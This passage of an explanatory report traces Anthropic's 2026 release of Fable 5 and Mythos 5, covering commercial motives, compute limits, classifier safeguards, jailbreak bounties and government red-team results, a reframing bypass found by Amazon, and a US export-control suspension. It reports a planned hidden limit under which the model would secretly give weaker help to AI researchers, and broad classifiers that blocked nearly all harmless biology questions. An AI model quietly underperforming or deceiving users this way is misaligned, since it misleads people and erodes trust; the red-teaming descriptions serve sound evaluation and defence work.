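The idea that Anthropic released the model to please investors is an inference from the dates and from its obvious interest in selling its best product. The link to the funding round is weak, because a public announcement on the same day came too late to bring in the money, although the investors may have known the plan in advance. The link to the listing is more plausible, because people deciding whether to buy shares in the autumn would look at summer sales, which would be lower if the company's best model were still restricted. But the listing was also a reason to be careful, because a bank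 robbery carried out with the help of Fable 5 would have been a disaster for a company about to sell shares.

Amodei told Chang that restricting Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. This is some evidence against the claim that the April decision was a marketing stunt. It also means that Anthropic had a financial reason to end the restriction as soon as it decently could. That reason may not have been pressing, because sales were growing so fast without a public Mythos-class model that Anthropic had trouble keeping up with demand.

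Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to the suggestion about the listing. On the general question of timing, Penn said the company now trusted its safeguards. Both explanations could be true, since a company can believe its safeguards are good enough and also welcome that conclusion because of a listing.

### Competition with OpenAI

The funding round made Anthropic worth more than OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI's most recent round, in March, had valued it at $852 billion. The two companies were competing for the same customers and apparently planning to go public at about the same time.

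The business analyst Ben Thompson made the fullest commercial argument in mid-June, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. He argued that AI developers spend enormous sums on a new model, but other companies soon train cheaper ones on its answers, and the developer loses its advantage before it has earned its money back. To escape this, a developer has to become the place where people do their work, which it can't do with a model they aren't allowed to use. Thompson added that records of real use are valuable for training, and that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5.

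The retention policy is real, but Thompson is guessing about the future when he says Anthropic wants the data for training. He offers no evidence beyond the incentive, and Anthropic has said that it will use the data only for safety and will not train on it. Thompson does not think the safety concerns are a pretext. He found it easy to believe that the cautious start in April was justified, and he thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its own arguments, which he also considers very good for business.

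Anthropic's forecast about its rivals fits this commercial reading. If they were going to catch up in 6 to 12 months, a model held back for a year would no longer have been ahead of theirs when it went on sale. Nobody at Anthropic has given this as a reason, so it too is an inference.

However, there is little sign that OpenAI forced Anthropic to act in June. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". OpenAI gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its own cyber-capable models, so Anthropic was not matching a competitor that had already made the same abilities available to everyone.

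### Computing capacity

Some outsiders suspected from the start that Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back because it didn't have enough computers to run it for everyone. On this account, the arrival of more computers in June explains the timing of the release. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials also had doubts about Anthropic's computing capacity, which they believed was smaller than its competitors'.

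Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's denial at the time, "Compute is not a constraint". But the spokesperson was responding to a report about adding about 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic could have had plenty of capacity for them and far too little for all its customers.

There is good evidence that Anthropic did not have enough capacity for everyone. It had told Fortune that growth was straining its systems, particularly at peak hours. Amodei told Chang that the company had planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. Capacity still limited the launch in June. Subscribers were to have Fable 5 in their plans for only two weeks, and would then have to pay extra until Anthropic had the capacity to restore it.

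Two things had improved since April. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run, although price is only indirect evidence of running costs. Anthropic had also signed large new contracts for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and the use of chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Nolan reports a $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, apparently the same as the SpaceX deal. The Decoder warned that the capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to come online, so by June the Colossus chips had probably helped most.

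Of the explanations that outsiders offered, limited computing capacity has the best evidence. A general release in April would have been very hard to supply, whatever Anthropic thought about the danger. But capacity can't explain everything. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview in April at a high price with tight limits on use, much as it rationed Fable 5 in June. And if it had only been waiting for more computing capacity, it had no need to double the staff working on safeguards or to annoy paying customers with classifiers that blocked harmless requests. Capacity probably affected when Anthropic could release a model and on what terms, but it doesn't explain the safeguards.

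### Was it a reversal?

Many reports treated the June release as a change of mind. Axios wrote that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. Nolan recalled that the company had "initially deemed Mythos-class models too dangerous to release".

This is only partly fair, given what Anthropic wrote in April. Anthropic had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it never released that model generally. The partners moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which was also restricted, and when its successor Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic again limited access to "a small set of vetted organizations". Anthropic also followed the order it had given in April, in the passage that Willison quoted in full at the time, by introducing new safeguards on an Opus model before releasing a Mythos-class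 model.

In its 9 June account of these events, Anthropic wrote that it had "hoped to eventually release Mythos-level capabilities to all our users" once it had strong enough safeguards. The wait turned out to be nine weeks. Anthropic's account accurately describes half of the April statement but omits the half that made the headlines.

The distinction between Mythos Preview and a Mythos-class model is also small. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5. A different name would not have reassured someone who was worried in April about the public having a model this capable. If they had a reason to be less worried in June, it was the safeguards.

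Anthropic's policy was conditional from the beginning, so "reversal" is the wrong word for it. The word better describes the practical result, because in June customers could buy a model at least as capable as the one they could not buy in April. The sharpest change was in Anthropic's opinion of its own safeguards, which shifted between 2 and 9 June with very little public explanation.

Whether the critics' word is right also depends on how well the safeguards worked. In April Anthropic withheld the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and in June it planned to keep withholding that ability from the public while selling the rest. That restriction would remain only if the classifiers worked. If attackers could get past them, Anthropic would have released what it had said was too dangerous, and the critics' word would be right.

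## 9 June 2026: the safeguards and restrictions on the public model

Without safeguards, the model that Anthropic released on 9 June was slightly better at hacking than the one it had withheld in April. On the Firefox test, it built a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. AISI found the two about equally good. The new model took over the institute's 32-step company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had, but did not complete the industrial network. No model had yet completed a third network, which had basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Anthropic's safeguards and restrictions determined how much of this ability the public could use.

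### One model, two products

Anthropic sells the model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that Fable 5 includes classifiers that can decline requests and that Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic can also lift the safeguards in one field and keep them in another. The Glasswing partners got the model with its cyber safeguards off. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. The launch post calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, so the names only roughly indicate what a user can do.

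Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform almost identically when no classifier is triggered. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

### What happens to a request

While Fable 5 works on a request, a probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity and passes any suspicious exchange to a separate language model. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. To adapt this design to hacking, Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated attackers generated. It gave the most weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those would allow large-scale misuse.

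In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers in place of Fable 5, and users see a notice naming the model that responded. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default. Anthropic's documentation shows the refusal with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. Developers can resend the request to another model or, according to Anthropic, have Opus 4.8 retry it automatically.

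Opus 4.8 has its own cyber classifiers, so both it and the public model should block a request to write ransomware. Both would usually block a penetration tester's requests too, unless Anthropic had already approved the tester for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 with that approval for professional security work.

Fallback makes false positives much less harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags a student's harmless question, the student still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was the best model Anthropic sold to the public until that morning. Without fallback, such broad classifiers would probably have been intolerable. Fallback also gave Anthropic a simple safety argument: if Opus 4.8 handles every hacking request, attackers get nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from Opus 4.8.

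That argument holds only if the classifiers catch the requests. They nearly always did when nobody tried to hide anything. On a test of exploiting known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The classifiers judge a conversation as it builds up, and the early steps of an attack can look like ordinary programming.

### Cybersecurity

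Anthropic later published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, in four categories.

| Category | Example | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by trying to break in | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a company exposes to the internet | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
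| Benign | Installing security patches | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. Some of it has honest uses, since defenders also practise avoiding detection, but Anthropic decided the potential harm was too great. High-risk work is routine for penetration testers. Only the client's permission distinguishes it from a crime, and a classifier cannot detect that permission.

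This is stricter than the April plan, in which Anthropic expected to block exploit development "in many or most cases" and listed the search for vulnerabilities as usually legitimate. Fable 5 blocks all exploit development and some searches for vulnerabilities. A search counts as low risk if other widely available models can easily find the flaw, and as high risk otherwise.

The reasoning behind this line is sound, because Fable 5 gives an attacker no advantage in finding a flaw that any model can find. But the line is very hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the classifier has to decide during the search. The line also moves whenever a rival releases a better model.

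Anthropic handles such uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a request look only slightly more innocent than it is. With a wide margin, such a jailbreak only gets the attacker an answer that was probably harmless anyway, such as help with routine defensive work. Reaching the model's dangerous abilities takes a much better jailbreak.

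### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic blocked biology even more broadly than hacking. Its earlier models had refused only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". People who asked about their symptoms or laboratory results could get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

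This was a change from April, when Anthropic expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. In June it still judged the risk low, and it had concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that Mythos 5 fell just short of the novel-weapons threshold, but it was less sure. Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow block because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific work. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas.

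Anthropic's main public example involved adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished variants of one such virus, and the models had to predict which changes would still let its outer shell assemble. Using reasoning alone, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

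The example is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic reported in its system card that every model it tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the specialised baseline, and the public could already use several of those models. Mythos 5 stood out for its judgement. When Anthropic supplied training data that was likely to mislead, Mythos 5 held steady, while the other models did worse than they had without the data. That is an advance, but Anthropic acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest property of a virus to predict.

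A better reason for the broad block is that harmful and useful biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that separates harmful from useful work needs careful rules, a lot of training data and repeated testing. Anthropic had first tried its cyber classifiers on two Opus models, but it apparently ran no comparable trial of a classifier for ordinary biology.

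Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It launched with a crude one instead, so that programmers and office workers could use the model while biologists waited. In August it introduced a narrower classifier that cut the number of biology requests falling back to an Opus model by about 85%. If Anthropic's judgement in August was right, most of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been turning away did not need blocking. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back.

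### Distillation

The third area was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic said it had caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. Someone who copied Fable 5 this way could release an almost equally capable model without safeguards. When a classifier flags a request as possible distillation, the request goes to Opus 4.8, so the copier gets answers from a weaker model.

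The classifiers also block attempts to extract the summaries of the model's reasoning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly published models, hypothesizes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that this is because a model's reasoning is unusually good material for training another model. He also complains that Anthropic has published too little about these attempts for outsiders to fully believe its claims.

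That complaint also applies to the classifier that blocks copying. Anthropic published test results for its cyber classifiers at launch but none for this one. The safety reason for it is plausible, since a copy would lack the model's other protections. But the danger is less direct than with hacking or biology, and the block also protects Anthropic's business from cheaper imitations.

### How many honest users the classifiers affect

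Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Those sessions could still include many from legitimate users, because attackers probably make up much less than 5% of users.

As an illustration, suppose people hold 10 million sessions with Fable 5, 5% of them (500,000) involve a fallback, and the classifiers catch 95% of malicious sessions. Anthropic has not published what share of sessions are malicious or what share of those it catches, so the table uses three possible values for the share that are malicious.

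| Malicious sessions | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions affected | Harmless sessions per malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 490,500 | about 52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 499,050 | about 525 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 499,905 | about 5,262 |

The answer depends almost entirely on how rare attackers are. If the classifiers caught only 80% of malicious sessions, the middle figure would rise from 525 to 624, a fairly small change. To lower it to 50, Anthropic would have to cut fallbacks to about 0.5% of sessions without missing more attackers.

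The "harmless" sessions include those of honest penetration testers, whom Anthropic meant to block, so not every interruption was a mistake by its own standard. The ratio also gives every session equal weight, although a slightly worse answer matters little to most users and preventing one attack on a hospital could outweigh many thousands of such answers. The 525 interruptions are harder to accept because they fall mainly on people in a few professions, so a biologist might trigger the classifiers all day while a lawyer never does.

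Programmers can also trigger the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model does by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 then finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, between Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and Mythos 5 at 88%. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test, but almost none of it on SWE-bench Pro.

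### How well the safeguards held up

Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break the cyber safeguards. Anthropic wrote hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the safeguards were the likely reason.

The result Anthropic publicised most came from a bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan, which found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Details in Anthropic's system card make this less impressive. The public part of the bounty, which accounts for the 1,000 hours, tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Two of about 100,000 attempts produced jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, which works out at about 36 seconds per attempt and suggests many quick tries and few sustained attacks.

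A smaller, private bounty tested Fable 5 itself and drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic acknowledged that participants in the bounty could not automate their attacks as heavily as a serious criminal would, and that its checks on who could join the private part had limited the number of participants.

Outside testers got different results on single requests. A partner that Anthropic did not name sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But AISI, using methods of its own, got answers to single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours.

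AISI then spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to longer tasks, in which the model acts step by step. It sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps, but could not reliably get it to complete an attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against using them to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. It was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5.

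This is the most worrying result, because AISI tested the final safeguards and made steady progress in less than three days. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It could have waited a few weeks to see whether AISI succeeded. In its favour, Anthropic could change the classifiers after the release, and it disclosed AISI's progress in the launch post.

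Other specialists found the safeguards hard to break, mostly while testing the Opus 4.8 version:

- Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox, after five days spent adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed.
- ALICE found that the classifiers were inconsistent on borderline requests, but it could not complete any of the tasks.

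Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that it had trained to be helpful without refusing. It had up to 400 turns for each task and could start again when a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the released system on more realistic tasks.

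The 57% matters for judging the May tests, in which Opus 4.8's safeguards blocked almost all undisguised hacking. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they confirm that a classifier can look almost perfect until someone tries to get past it. Fable 5's 5% is better evidence because it comes from an attacker that kept trying.

Together, the tests are good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than Anthropic's earlier public models and that an ordinary criminal would get little from it. They can't rule out misuse by a skilled team with a month and plenty of money. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, and it was counting on catching the jailbreaks that got through.

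### Keeping records for 30 days

To catch jailbreaks in time, Anthropic began keeping all requests to Mythos-class models, and all the answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. Large spying or extortion campaigns are also easier to recognise from many messages together than from any single one.

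The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses whose contracts had let them use Claude with no records kept, including those that used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They had to accept the record-keeping or stay with older models.

Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and limited who could see it. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

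Some customers objected anyway. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), relaying a report by The Verge that cited sources, says Microsoft limited its own employees' use of the model because of the data retention rule. Meanwhile GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding tool, with a notice that it required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there. A company can reasonably sell a product that it considers unsuitable for its own secrets, but the contrast shows how much some businesses disliked the rule. Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports.

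The rule was easier to justify on safety grounds than most of the blocks, because the launch tests had shown that skilled attackers could make progress. But it required customers to trust Anthropic's promises about data that many of them had paid specifically not to hand over.

### Prices and access

Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Businesses that paid by use had full access to Fable 5 from the first day, while subscribers were to get two weeks at no extra cost, ending on 22 June. That limit was due to computing capacity, not safety.

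Access to the restricted abilities grew more slowly. Anthropic planned to keep adding Glasswing partners in consultation with the US government, but the wider trusted access programme for security organisations still had no date. The biology programme was to begin within weeks with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. On 9 June, almost everyone with a legitimate need for the blocked abilities still had no way to get vetted.

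### The hidden limits on AI research

The launch post described safeguards in three areas, and the 319-page system card described a fourth. Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people working on the most advanced language models, for example those building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. The original passage, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust the model itself, and there would be no fallback.

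Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break that ban.

Anthropic did not explain why the limit had to be secret. Secrecy can make a safeguard harder to avoid, because people can't tell when it has triggered. But honest users can't tell either, so a researcher might spend weeks on an idea, see it fail and never learn that the limit had made the model less helpful. Anthropic would also have lost its best source of information about false positives, since people can't complain about a limit they don't notice.

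Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

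Many of the critics did not object to safeguards in general. Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they were frustrating, and asked why it had not simply built another visible filter for AI research. Willison also objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers.

Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, a day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson told Fortune. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. It published a corrected system card on 11 June.

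Anthropic kept the limit and added a further justification. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the safeguards also protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The original passage had referred to other developers in general. The two reasons are compatible, but the classifier applied to university laboratories in California as well as to foreign adversaries.

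The quick correction removed the worst part of the policy. Lambert praised the change but said it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more generally that a developer can train a model to behave well and then alter its behaviour while it is running, so users need guarantees about both the training and any later changes.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had raised an objection that a notice could not resolve. He argued that if AI research with the best model is dangerous, the company that owns the model should be the first to stop. Anthropic continued to use its best model for its own research while limiting what others could do with theirs. It could reply that it had better safeguards than most of its rivals, but critics would then have to trust its judgement of itself on the day it had apologised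 for a mistake.

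## 12 June to 1 July 2026: the government suspension and the return of the model

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone by that night. The department allowed more than a hundred American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

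### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. In launch week its researchers found that Fable 5 would do some security work it had refused to do if they presented the task as ordinary code repair. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

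Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound less accidental. According to the article, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other companies, which it does not name, called that evening or the next morning.

Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm on Friday they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the officials gave no further details. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Anthropic could also have complied by fixing the bypass. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Dario Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm both models were off. Anthropic's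 other models stayed available.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

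Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides had also fallen out over Project Glasswing. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. (These are presumably the roughly 150 new members that Anthropic announced on 2 June.) One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends government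 networks, was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have given officials a reason for action that some of them already wanted.

The government also knew the launch was coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. If the second is right, the government changed its mind within days, based on one report.

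### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet or billing address may show a customer's location, but not their nationality. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so checking documents would have taken a long time. But the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the model off for everybody.

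Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had vetted. But large technology companies and banks employ many foreign nationals, so even these customers could not easily have used the model without breaking the order.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 export control law, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

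*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the order surprised export lawyers. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely, and the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

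Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Commerce withdrew the order, but that did not settle whether it had been lawful, so the department might issue another like it.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to take a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gives federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The director of the NSA will use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers can give the government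 access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government would also help choose those partners.

The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's letter imposed a licensing requirement under export law, and the executive order leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone. The two were legally compatible but gave developers conflicting signals about licensing. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as one would expect under a licensing system.

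Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the executive order was the current framework for releases, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it (S&P Global, 2026). That threat makes the framework voluntary only in a narrow sense. In June, one person had told Axios that the letter to Anthropic was already "a de-facto licensing regime".

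On 12 June the voluntary arrangement did not exist yet, and the agencies had seven weeks left to design it. Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act. The executive order had more influence on the settlement, because several of Anthropic's promises at the end of June closely followed its terms.

### What the bypass showed

The government gave its reasons mostly in private. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and officials insisted to Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence. Kessler later told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. The call may still have prompted the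 evaluation, since the letter went out the day after the call.

The concern was reasonable on its face, because only the safeguards keep the public from using Fable 5's hacking abilities. Before the launch, Trajectory Labs had spent five days adapting a jailbreak to the launch safeguards. A change of wording that anyone might think of takes much less work, and an official who had just learned that it worked could fairly ask what else would.

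Anthropic replied that less capable models could produce the same results. When it gave them the same code, several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's least capable tier.

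In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and a request to find and fix flaws in some code, but did not mention the exploit. Anthropic disclosed the exploit on 30 June, but wrote that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Defenders do write exploits to check that a patch works. But under Anthropic's own published categories, exploit development is high-risk work that Fable 5 should always block. The safeguards had therefore failed to block work they were meant to block, even if the failure did no harm.

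One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, backed Anthropic after reading the report. She runs Luta Security, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that tested the patches. She did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

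*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that consulting Moussouris may have made matters worse because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That view of her may help explain how the officials behaved, but it doesn't affect whether her analysis was right.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, had warned in April that openly published models would soon catch up. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is an awkward defence of Anthropic, which says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model and argued that Fable 5's safeguards kept those unique abilities from the public. Moussouris also signed the letter, but acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report.

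The tests that Anthropic described are weaker evidence than it suggested. The flaws in Amazon's test were already public or planted, and weak models can often find such flaws. When Haiku 4.5 matches Fable 5 on a task, the most likely reason is that the task is easy. To find out whether the technique unlocked abilities that weaker models lack, someone would have to try it with Fable 5 on well-checked software with hard, unknown flaws and compare the results with Opus 4.8's. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that the Amazon report showed nothing alarming, but it doesn't show what a patient attacker could have done with the same technique.

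| Who | What they checked | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Whether Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed | Descriptions of its report by others |
| Moussouris | The Amazon report | Her account of it |
| Anthropic | Whether weaker models could match the results | A summary, with the names of the models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The old and new safeguards | One sentence from Anthropic |
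| Commerce Department | The risk of the models reaching hostile users | Its conclusion |

The Amazon report and the government's evaluation are the two documents that would help outsiders most, but neither appears to be public. Kessler said there had been no interagency review, because letters of this kind do not require one. When a congresswoman pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

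### The return of the models

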